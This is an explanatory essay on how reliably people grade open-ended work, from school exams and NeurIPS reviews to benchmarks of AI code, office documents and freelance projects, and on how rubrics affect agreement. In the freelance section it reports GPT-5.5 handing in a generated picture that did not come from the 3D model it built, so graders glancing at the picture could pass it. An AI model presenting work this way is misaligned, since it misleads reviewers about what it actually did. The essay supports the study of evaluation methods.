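Sherwood, a critic of the grading system who writes for the schools magazine *SecEd*, says that at 50% reliability one might as well toss a coin to decide whether the grade on a certificate is the definitive one. That is correct, but the grades are far from random, since a random guess on a nine-grade scale would match the definitive grade only about one time in nine. Sherwood also complains that the exam regulator, Ofqual, published these subject figures only once, in 2018. Ofqual maintains that marking is generally good and about as consistent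 as in other countries.

These figures measure agreement with senior examiners, so they are only as good a guide to accuracy as those examiners' judgement. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that some answers could legitimately receive more than one mark, and that the boards' systems record only one. When most examiners give an answer the same mark and it differs from the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong.

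### Creative work without written criteria

Unlike examiners, creativity researchers have never agreed on what a mark scheme should contain. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which doesn't use one. She defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people who know the field, independently agree that it is.

In the procedure Cseh and Jeffries describe, researchers first collect works that people produced for the same or a similar task, such as making a collage. Several judges with experience in the field then rate each work's creativity relative to the others. The judges work alone, see the works in different random orders and receive no training or rubric. The researchers then calculate the reliability of the ratings, which by convention should be at least 0.70.

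Amabile's judges usually passed this test. When psychologists, art teachers and artists rated children's collages, reliability was lowest among the psychologists (0.73) and highest among the art teachers (0.88). She noted that artists weren't clearly more reliable than other people, and suggested that collages may be simple enough for most people to judge. Familiarity may also explain why novices and experts in a later study agreed more about short stories than about poems.

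Such figures are hard to compare when panels differ in size, and Amabile's ranged from three judges to 21. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel of three reaches a reliability of 0.70 if each judge has a reliability of 0.44, while a panel of 21 reaches it if each has a reliability of only 0.10.

The technique also makes agreement and accuracy the same by definition. If creativity is whatever qualified judges agree on, the judges can't be collectively wrong about it. This is a reasonable way to study whether rewards make people more creative, because a researcher only needs to compare works within a set. It wouldn't work for the clinic plan, which has to get patients seen sooner. Because the ratings are relative, they also can't show whether any of the collages is good.

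### Comparing two pieces at a time

Education researchers also use pairwise comparisons, which they call comparative judgement. Graders repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Comparing essays avoids the problem of some graders being stricter than others.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, explain two ways to measure how reliable these scores are. The more common one, scale separation reliability, is

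SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²,

where SD² is the variance of the scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.8, this gives (4 − 0.64) / 4 = 0.84. The other measure, split-halves reliability, divides the graders at random into two groups, calculates a separate set of scores from each group's choices, and correlates the two sets. Researchers repeat the split many times and take the average or the median.

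In 2019, Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 sets of comparisons from education. Of the study characteristics they examined, only the number of comparisons per piece of work was significantly related to scale separation reliability. They found that each piece needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since each comparison involves two pieces, ranking 100 essays would take 500 to 700 judgements for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

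Kinnear and colleagues extended this work to 101 sets of comparisons, about a quarter of them from outside education. The median was 0.91 for scale separation reliability and 0.79 for split-halves reliability. Much of this gap arises because each half contains only half of the graders. Correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula (k = 2) raises 0.79 to 0.88.

These figures are high for work such as essays, but they describe the pooled result of many judgements, not how often two graders would pick the same essay. Scale separation reliability can also be badly misleading. In one unpublished study with nine novice graders, it was 0.76 while split-halves reliability was 0.26. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that scale separation reliability may be too high when graders apply different standards. This makes sense because one grader's 40 choices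 all reflect the same taste, so they are weaker evidence of what another group would choose than 40 choices by 40 people.

More comparisons don't raise reliability much when people like different things. In three studies of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, members of the public made more than 100 comparisons of each product in total, but scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8. Reliability may also have been low because each person made only three to five comparisons. A similar study of cola drinks, in which each person made ten, had higher reliability.

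### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewing research is closer to checking the hardest work people now give AI systems. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers by sending a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and its own area chair, a more senior researcher who recommended a decision.

In 2014, 166 papers went through both committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101 and split on the other 43, or 26%. That gives a kappa of 0.33. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with more than five times as many papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees split on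 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Kappa was about 0.35. (This counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreed rejections. Without them it would be 0.31.)

The committees disagreed about accepted papers more than these percentages suggest. In 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, while only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other. They mostly agreed on rejections, partly because they rejected most papers.

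The committees agreed even less about the best papers. If the conference had accepted only papers recommended for a talk or a special mention, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. Raw agreement would still have been about 95%, because both committees would have rejected nearly every paper, but this is only 8% better than chance.

Agreement among reviewers did not guarantee that another committee would reach the same decision. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Reviewers discuss papers with each other, so agreement within a committee may partly reflect persuasion.

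The scores from 2014 are also weak evidence of this. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After removing strictness, they found that shared quality and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the variance. The average scores of two independent groups of three such reviewers should then correlate at 0.75, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The actual correlation between the committees was 0.55. One possible explanation is that discussion made scores within each committee more similar than they would have been if the reviewers had worked alone.

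Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, they said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, reviewers differed over how valuable the work was, or one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Accepting an incorrect proof is a mistake, but reasonable people can disagree about a paper's importance.

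### Does agreement fall as answers become more open?

The chance of receiving the definitive grade is more than a third lower in English exams, which call for essays, than in mathematics exams, where most questions have short answers that are right or wrong. The openness of the English questions probably explains some of this gap, but exams in the two subjects also differ in other ways that affect the figures.

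Dividing an exam into more questions can make its total mark much more reliable. Suppose one exam has 40 questions worth two marks each and another has four essays worth 20 marks each. If examiners' errors on each question have a standard deviation of a tenth of its marks, and errors on different questions are independent, the error in the total will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 marks on the first exam and 4 marks on the second, because errors cancel out more across 40 small questions than across four large ones.

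The reliability of grades also depends on how many marks each grade spans. If the total mark has a standard deviation of 3 marks, a candidate in the middle of a grade will receive that grade about 68% of the time if it is 6 marks wide, and about 95% of the time if it is 12 marks wide. Rhead and colleagues explain that grades are narrow when an exam has failed to spread candidates out. They had to assume that computers mark multiple-choice questions perfectly, which favours exams with many such questions.

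A fairer comparison would use questions worth the same number of marks. Rhead and colleagues looked at six-mark questions in seven subjects, including physics, history and English language. They compared how often examiners gave exactly the definitive mark with rates from other countries, which ranged from 46% to 75%. They single out geography, not English, as being near the bottom of this range. This suggests the steep drop in the table comes partly from how the exams are built. But six-mark questions leave out the long essays where openness should matter most.

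The other studies don't settle the matter, because they measure different things. Amabile's judges had no criteria for rating collages, which can be made in a practically unlimited number of ways, yet a panel of art teachers reached a reliability of 0.88. Kappa was only about a third for NeurIPS reviewers, who had written instructions and technical training. These figures don't show that collages are easier to judge than research, because the first is for a panel's average score and the second is for single decisions, many of them borderline.

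Reliability also depends on how much the quality of the work varies. If the real quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of 10 points and a grader's errors do too, reliability is 0.5. If the same grader makes errors of the same size on a set whose quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, reliability falls to 0.2. Conference submissions come mostly from trained researchers, so their quality may vary less than that of children's collages.

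A direct test would have the same graders mark closed and open questions that are worth equal marks and whose answers vary equally in quality. Without such a test, we can reasonably expect graders to agree less on more open work, but the exam table is a poor basis for predicting how much less.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Agreement between two committees doesn't show that their decisions are correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two NeurIPS committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting each paper's references. In the 2021 experiment, the committees split on 23% of papers. If each paper has one correct decision, exactly one committee was wrong on each of those papers, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. On each of the other 77%, both may have been right or both wrong, so the results fit any average error rate from 11.5% to 88.5%. People reject the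 upper figure because they trust the reviewers' expertise, which the experiment didn't test.

Making graders more consistent can do harm if they all come to make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be good. If every committee undervalues a certain kind of paper, such papers never get in, whereas varied committees will sometimes accept them.

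### Testing accuracy without an answer key

Researchers can get some ground truth by planting errors. A researcher could take a sound clinic plan, change it so that it needs more nurse hours than the clinic has, and count how many managers approve it. The mistake isn't in dispute, because the researcher put it there. The managers should also see unaltered plans, because someone who rejects everything would seem to catch every planted mistake. The exam boards' hidden answers are a similar test, except that the known mark is a senior examiner's opinion.

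This method covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A subtly bad strategy is harder to plant than a wrong total, so a manager could do well on the test and still approve plans based on a misunderstanding of why patients are waiting. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Rhead and colleagues likewise warn that if exam boards used only straightforward hidden answers, marking would look more consistent than it is.

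Another way to test reviewers' judgments is to see how the work turns out. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at identifying the best. For accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. This may be because clearly written papers both reassure reviewers and attract readers.

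The result is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it looks. Citations measure influence, and a careful paper on an unfashionable subject can be good without being influential. The accepted papers also all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Acceptance itself can also affect citations, since appearing at a leading conference brings a paper readers. The problem is worse for a clinic plan, because a plan that the manager rejects never gets tried. Later outcomes can show that the manager approved a bad plan, but not that the manager rejected a good one.

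The remaining option is to compare ordinary graders with people who have more time or expertise. This is often the only practical choice, and it can catch mistakes due to haste or ignorance. An expert who spends a day on the staffing figures in a clinic plan will find things that a manager misses in ten minutes. But this comparison can't catch mistakes that the experts share, and it gives no clear standard when they disagree. After the 2021 experiment, senior NeurIPS reviewers of the disputed papers could read the other committee's reviews and discussion. They said the other committee had been right in only 7% of their responses, and stood by their own decision in 45%.

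## On which open-ended tasks do graders of AI work agree?

Studies in which people graded AI-written code, office documents and freelance projects have reported agreement ranging from 57% to 94%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions graders answered and in how researchers counted agreement. Agreement also depends on how obvious the AI's mistakes are, so a figure for last year's models may not hold for this year's.

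### Code that passes its tests

Software is among the more constrained kinds of open-ended work because a computer can do part of the checking. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code and decide which changes to merge. If a function crashes when it receives an empty list, for example, the tests may check only that the patch stops the crash, while the maintainer also wants to know whether it ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover.

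METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two checks. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

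The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treats the rejections as noise and divides the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Dividing by 68% gives the share of good patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have a share of about 41%, not 50%. So the adjustment may overstate the share of good patches. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

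When the tests and the maintainers disagreed, it was usually because the tests had passed a patch that the maintainers rejected. METR had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR didn't choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that failing the tests is good evidence against a patch, while passing them is much weaker evidence for it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that in everyday use, developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code, so the tool often writes both. The developer then has to check the tests too, because they are no longer independent evidence about the code.

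METR's study can't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same AI patch, because only one maintainer reviewed each. The gap between the tests and the maintainers' decisions was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and 43 for pytest, a testing tool. Since a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, pytest's larger gap could come from the project or from that maintainer being strict.

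The 68% figure is the closest to a measure of agreement, since it compares a new reviewer's decision with the project's original one. It covers only patches that the project had accepted, so it doesn't measure agreement about bad patches. With 47 patches, it also has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points. The maintainers may have rejected some patches because the set-up didn't let them run their usual automated checks. But they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR concludes that some of the disagreement is subjective and concerns the final work needed before a patch is ready.

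### Professional documents

No test suite can check a sales forecast or a presentation for executives, so researchers have to ask people in the relevant occupation to judge them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a finished version by a human expert.

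For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI versions with the human one. They saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled documents, and ranked the documents from best to worst, with ties allowed. The graders could sometimes tell which was which, for example because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Each comparison took over an hour. Experts grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional would need to do the work itself.

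That cost determines whether it's worth trying an AI system at all. If an expert tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time a person takes and w is the probability that the model's version is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues used each model's rate of beating the human version for w. With GPT-5, at 39%, the expert would work about 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, the expert would be slower, because reviewing would take more time than it saved. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also counts a result as good whenever the reviewer approves it, so a reviewer who approves bad work seems to save time.

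Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time by the benchmark's measure, which isn't quite the share of identical verdicts. A grader's verdict on a document counts as 1 if they prefer the AI version, 0 if they prefer the human one and 0.5 if they call it a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂, the agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if their verdicts are opposite, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. The researchers average these scores over every pair of graders who judged the same document, then over all the documents. For example, if two graders prefer the AI version of a document and a third calls it a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so agreement on that document is about 67%.

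A figure of 71% can therefore result from different patterns of agreement. If nobody ever called a tie, 71% of pairs would give the same verdict and 29% would give opposite ones. If every disagreement involved a tie, only 42% of pairs would give the same verdict, but none would give opposite ones.

Graders would also score fairly well by guessing. Two people who chose at random between the AI and human versions would score 50%, or 56% if they also called ties a third of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues say that chance-corrected measures such as kappa apply less directly to scores of this kind, though weighted forms of kappa do allow for ordered verdicts. Correcting the 71% score for chance gives 0.42 with the 50% baseline and about 0.35 with the 56% baseline.

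The researchers also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with people less often on work from OpenAI's more capable models. The grader was based on GPT-5, so it may have favoured work like its own.

Experts agreed most about the weaker models, because those models' documents were easier to tell apart from the human ones and less likely to be preferred. If this pattern holds, experts should agree less as models approach professional quality, even if they judge as carefully as before.

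A document could also lose a comparison and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human version. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23%, the new grader thought GPT-5's version was better. A manager who only wants to know whether a document is fit to send would learn little from which version won.

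### Freelance projects

A graphic designer or architect often has more freedom than someone writing a report. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 real freelance projects, including 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and music. Half of the projects took the freelancers who originally did them more than 11.5 hours.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, asked trained workers and subject experts whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. These graders saw the client's brief, the input files and both finished products, and took 11.4 minutes on average. Three people graded each project independently, and the majority decided.

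The graders agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts, but almost all the work was unacceptable. The best AI agent passed on only 2.5% of projects, so a grader who rejected everything without looking at it would have matched the final verdict at least 97.5% of the time.

Kappa would show how far the graders' 94.4% agreement exceeds chance, but it depends on how often individual graders passed a project, which the paper doesn't report. If 94.4% is the agreement between pairs of graders, kappa would be 0.27 if each grader passed 4% of the work and 0.50 if each passed 6%. The 94.4% figure therefore mostly shows that graders can agree about obvious failures, which were common. Nearly 18% of the AI products had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One common failing was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

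The graders agreed much less when they had to say which of two AI products was closer to meeting the brief, or whether the two were equally close. These comparisons took 17.4 minutes on average, and two graders gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. In the other 37.2% of cases, one grader called a tie and the other didn't. Counting these cases as half an agreement, as GDPval's formula does, gives a total of about 75%. On that measure, the graders agreed slightly more about freelance projects than GDPval's experts did about office documents (71%).

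| Work | Graders | Average time | Question | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patches (METR) | Maintainers of the project | Not reported | Would you merge this patch? | None for AI patches; 68% of merged human patches accepted again |
| Office documents (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in the occupation | Over an hour | Which version is better, or is it a tie? | 71%, with half credit for a tie against a preference |
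| Freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | Trained workers and subject experts | 11.4 minutes | Would a reasonable client accept this? | 94.4%, when nearly all the work failed |
| Pairs of AI products for freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | Trained workers and subject experts | 17.4 minutes | Which is closer to meeting the brief, or are they equal? | 56.9%, counting identical verdicts only |

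The two rows about freelance projects are the most informative comparison because the projects and the kind of grader are the same. Agreement was 94% when graders decided whether to accept one product, but 57% when they compared two. A design brief allows many different solutions in both cases, so it is hard to use the table to rank kinds of work by how much graders agree about them.

Graders will also have a harder job as fewer failures are obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time. These changes may be needed soon. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model on the benchmark in 2026, passes on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. If each grader passes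 about 16% of the work, two graders will agree by chance about 73% of the time, so 94% agreement would now be impressive. The update doesn't include a new figure for agreement between graders.

It does include an example of how graders could all agree and be wrong. One project called for photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room but also supplied a good-looking picture, which it made with an image generator and not from the 3D model. Graders who looked only at the picture might all approve it. A grader has to open the 3D file to catch the problem.

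The Center for AI Safety tuned its automated judge to match people's overall pass rate on earlier models, but found that it did poorly on the newest ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The human verdicts, which the Center labels "ground truth", are the majority opinion of a few graders and may not be accurate.

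Mazeika and colleagues did check some of those opinions. They re-examined every AI product that graders had passed. Two of them also graded a random sample of 50 projects and found no good work that the graders had wrongly rejected. From that sample, they could be 95% confident only that such mistakes affected no more than 5.8% of projects. At that upper limit, the best agent's true pass rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. The researchers could also have overlooked the same things as the graders.

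### Stories, advice and less defined work

All three benchmarks test work that is less open-ended than much of what people ask AI to do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as well-defined and relatively self-contained. Experts judged 89% of GDPval's requests to be about as clear as they would expect in real life. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The experiment didn't measure whether graders disagreed more about the shortened tasks, but they might well have, since a grader also has to decide what a vague request meant.

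Fiction and personal advice give readers even more room to disagree. The Remote Labor Index leaves out most such writing, partly because AI systems could already do many content-writing projects. Individual students and poets agreed little about which human-written poems were creative. Readers could agree more about AI poems if some were obviously bad, or less if they were all competent and similar.

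To measure agreement about such work, researchers need many people to rate the same text. Votes on a public site like Arena aren't well suited to this, because visitors usually judge answers to their own questions. Small panels can make divided opinion look like consensus. If 60% of readers prefer one story and 40% prefer another, a panel of three will still be unanimous 28% of the time. With 25 readers, unanimity would be extremely unlikely, and the share who preferred the first story would usually fall between 50% and 70%.

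### Mistakes and differences of taste

We can't tell from an agreement rate why graders disagreed. Suppose one version of every GDPval document really is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the better version about 82% of the time. Two experts will then agree about 71% of the time (0.823² + 0.177² = 0.71). Two randomly chosen experts will agree just as often if neither version is really better but about 82% of experts prefer one style and 18% the other, or if experts are systematically misled and pick the worse version about 82% of the time.

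None of the figures in this section shows by itself how accurate the graders are. Wang and colleagues instead define the verifiability of a coding agent's work as how well people's verdicts match the true ones.

To find out why graders disagree, researchers could ask them to judge the same work again after they have had time to forget it. If the disagreement is due to carelessness, graders will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. If two readers usually prefer different stories but each repeats their own choice 90% of the time, their disagreement is stable. It may still come from a mistake, because a manager who is always taken in by confident prose will give the same wrong verdict twice.

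Showing graders the evidence helps with stable mistakes. An accountant who prefers a forecast should change their mind when another points out that its total is wrong, but if they disagree about whether the charts look too plain, there may be nothing to correct. This test isn't perfect either, since people can be stubborn, as the senior NeurIPS reviewers may have been, or give in to a persuasive colleague.

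Graders sometimes disagree because they have different goals. One manager may judge a clinic plan by the average patient wait, and another by the longest waits. Both can predict the plan's effects correctly and still give opposite verdicts. If they then agree on which patients matter most, regrade the plan, and no longer disagree, neither had made a mistake.

The reasons graders give for their verdicts offer some evidence about where they are likely to agree. The maintainers in METR's study could reject a patch for not solving the problem, breaking other code or being poorly written. A grader can confirm the first two by running the program. Code quality is partly a matter of convention, though a maintainer who must look after the code for years has good reasons to care about it. In GDPval, GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and getting calculations right,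 while Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. Two experts could notice the same strengths in a pair of documents and still prefer different ones because they weigh accuracy and appearance differently.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of differences in taste by telling graders to judge the work as a reasonable client would, not by their own preferences. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs a single verdict. But it can raise agreement without making the verdict more useful to a particular client, whose taste may be unusual but legitimate.

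### What disagreement means for a check

If graders disagree because some made independent mistakes, a majority vote can correct many of those mistakes. More time, better tools and relevant expertise would also help.

A majority vote is a poor way to catch a flaw that is hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose a clinic plan counts the same nurse twice, and each of three managers independently has a 30% chance of noticing. At least two of them will notice only 22% of the time, so a majority vote will usually approve the plan. At least one will notice 66% of the time. It would be better for the managers to list the problems they find and then check each one. One person who can point to the double-counted nurse should outweigh two who missed it. Checking also keeps false alarms from blocking good work. METR, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all asked graders to explain their decisions, which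 makes such checks possible.

When graders disagree about taste, adding more of them only improves the estimate of how many people prefer each option. That estimate is useful to a publisher who wants to sell as many books as possible. It's less useful to someone choosing a story for one child, who should ask the child. Averaging can also favour a story that nobody loves. If half the readers give a strange story 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, it gets the same average as a bland story that everyone gives 6.

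Confusing graders' mistakes with differences in what they want matters most when their choices are used to train a model. If 82% of graders prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of about 1.5 points, whether the other 18% made a mistake or wanted something different. Overriding the 18% is right if they made a mistake, but if they wanted something different, the reward model favors the majority at their expense. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would only give a more precise estimate of the same lead.

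Graders who disagree about goals can settle them before grading starts. The clinic's managers could agree on which wait to shorten and what they're willing to spend, then judge the plan. If they can't agree, they need to negotiate or let someone with authority decide, because they can't work out whose wait matters most by reading the plan more carefully.

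## Do rubrics make judgements of open-ended work more reliable?

Once the clinic's managers agree on which wait to shorten, they can put that goal and everything else they expect from a plan into a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for scoring work. Rubrics usually help graders agree, and on some tasks graders who share one agree almost perfectly. But graders can agree on every criterion and still approve a bad plan if the criteria leave out what makes a plan work.

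### Splitting one judgement into many

A manager without a rubric weighs a plan's aims, costs and chances of success all at once. A manager with a rubric decides separately whether the plan meets each criterion, and a formula then combines the verdicts. A common one is

score = Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j,

where s_j is 1 if the work meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a plan that meets the first and the last scores 70%.

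Suppose the managers write the following rubric, give every line the same weight and approve any plan that meets at least five lines:

1. The plan states which wait it would shorten and by how much.
2. It fits on one page.
3. It proposes at least three changes.
4. It gives the cost of each change.
5. It names someone responsible for each change.
6. It sets a date for measuring the wait again.

A nurse notices that her clinic tells all its morning patients to come at nine o'clock, so most of them sit waiting while others are seen. She proposes spreading the appointments across the morning, which should cut the average wait from forty minutes to fifteen, and measuring the wait again in a month. This is a good plan, but it fails a rubric with six criteria because it meets only three. It contains only one change, gives no cost and names nobody.

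A chatbot writes a plan meant to achieve the same reduction with a second receptionist, a check-in touchscreen and clearer signs. The plan fits on a page, gives a cost and a name for each change, and sets a date for measuring the wait, so it meets all six lines of the rubric. But it would hardly shorten the wait, because patients would still arrive together and queue for the same doctors. Two managers applying the rubric separately would agree on nearly every line, and both would approve the wrong plan.

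The managers could add a line requiring the changes to address the main cause of the wait. That would bring the rubric closer to what they want, but this line would be much harder to judge than the others because they would have to know why patients are waiting. Lines that are easy to agree on tend to describe a plan's form, and the most important lines often require the same judgement that the managers hoped the rubric would replace.

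*The use of scoring rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007) reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in education and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have separate criteria, are specific to the task, and come with example answers or training for the graders. Even so, in most of the estimates it collected, graders agreed exactly only 55% to 75% of the time. It also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make a judgement valid, because the score may not measure what the teacher wanted to assess.

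### Given criteria and chosen criteria

Two studies from 2026 reported very different levels of agreement. Graders received finished criteria in one study and wrote their own in the other.

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on visual material such as floor plans and X-rays. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours preparing the files, solving the task and writing a rubric. The rubrics have 71 criteria on average. For 50 of the tasks, three other experts each judged the same AI-made document against the rubric. Pairs of experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time.

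The experts passed about 66% of the criteria, so their agreement wasn't high just because nearly all the work was bad, as it was with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A version of kappa for several graders came to 0.996. Singh and colleagues expected something like this because their criteria are factual checks. A criterion might give the correct value for a calculation and how far an answer may differ from it. The expert who wrote the rubric had already done the hard part, which was working out that value.

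In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who clashes with its culture. To check their automated grading, they asked three people with experience of grading such cases to read the case, the question and the instructor's solution. Each wrote a checklist of criteria before seeing the model's answer, then scored the answer by the share of those criteria it met.

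Three graders scored the same ten answers, and only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. On one case, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. However, ten answers is a small sample.

The first percentage is for single verdicts on mostly factual criteria, while the second is for total scores on work that is partly a matter of opinion. A rough calculation makes them comparable. The business graders' checklists had about ten criteria, so two total scores are within ten points of each other if they differ by no more than one criterion. If two graders shared a ten-item checklist and agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, their totals would almost always be within ten points.

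The different measures therefore don't explain the gap between the studies, but the different subjects might. Business advice may be harder to judge than a calculation, no matter who writes the checklist.

### Where does the disagreement go?

The contrast may mean that a shared rubric moves disagreement into the choice of criteria rather than removing it. The graders in the first study may have agreed only because somebody else had already chosen the criteria.

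The business study offers some support for this. After scoring each answer, the graders saw a checklist that a language model had written from the instructor's solution. They rated every checklist acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 96% of comparisons they said it closely matched their own criteria or was different but still valid. So the graders accepted more than one set of criteria, and different sets could lead to different scores. But Patel and colleagues note that graders also differed in how much they required before giving credit, which can happen even with identical criteria.

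A better test, which neither study ran, would have people grade the same answers once with their own rubrics and once with each other's. The disagreement comes from the choice of criteria if the scores change with the rubric, and from how people apply the criteria if the scores change with the grader.

A third study suggests that much disagreement can remain after the criteria are fixed. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software tasks from Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. Senior engineers wrote vague requests like those they receive at work, along with rubrics that cover judgement as well as working code. In one task, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organisations. The app can already do this, so a good engineer would point to the existing feature. Claude Opus 5.5 instead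 built a second system, which passed all 267 of its tests.

On five tasks from the wider pool that the benchmark draws on, a second engineer repeated the first one's grading. They agreed on only 85% of 293 verdicts, even though they used the same criteria. Independent graders might have agreed less often, because when three automated graders had all reached the same verdict, both engineers saw it before giving their own.

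Two graders who share a ten-line checklist and agree on each line 85% of the time would give total scores within ten points of each other about 80% of the time, if their disagreements are independent and equally likely to go either way. If one grader is always stricter, this falls to about 54%, not far above the 46.7% in the business study. So a shared rubric of this kind might help a lot or only a little, depending on whether the graders' disagreements cancel out.

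Doctors also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians. It includes 34 "consensus" criteria, each used for a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it applied. The researchers compared physicians' verdicts on these criteria with other physicians' and with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 on a measure of agreement with the physicians, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. The average physician scored lower than GPT-4.1 on five of the benchmark's seven themes, so the physicians were also far from agreeing perfectly with each other.

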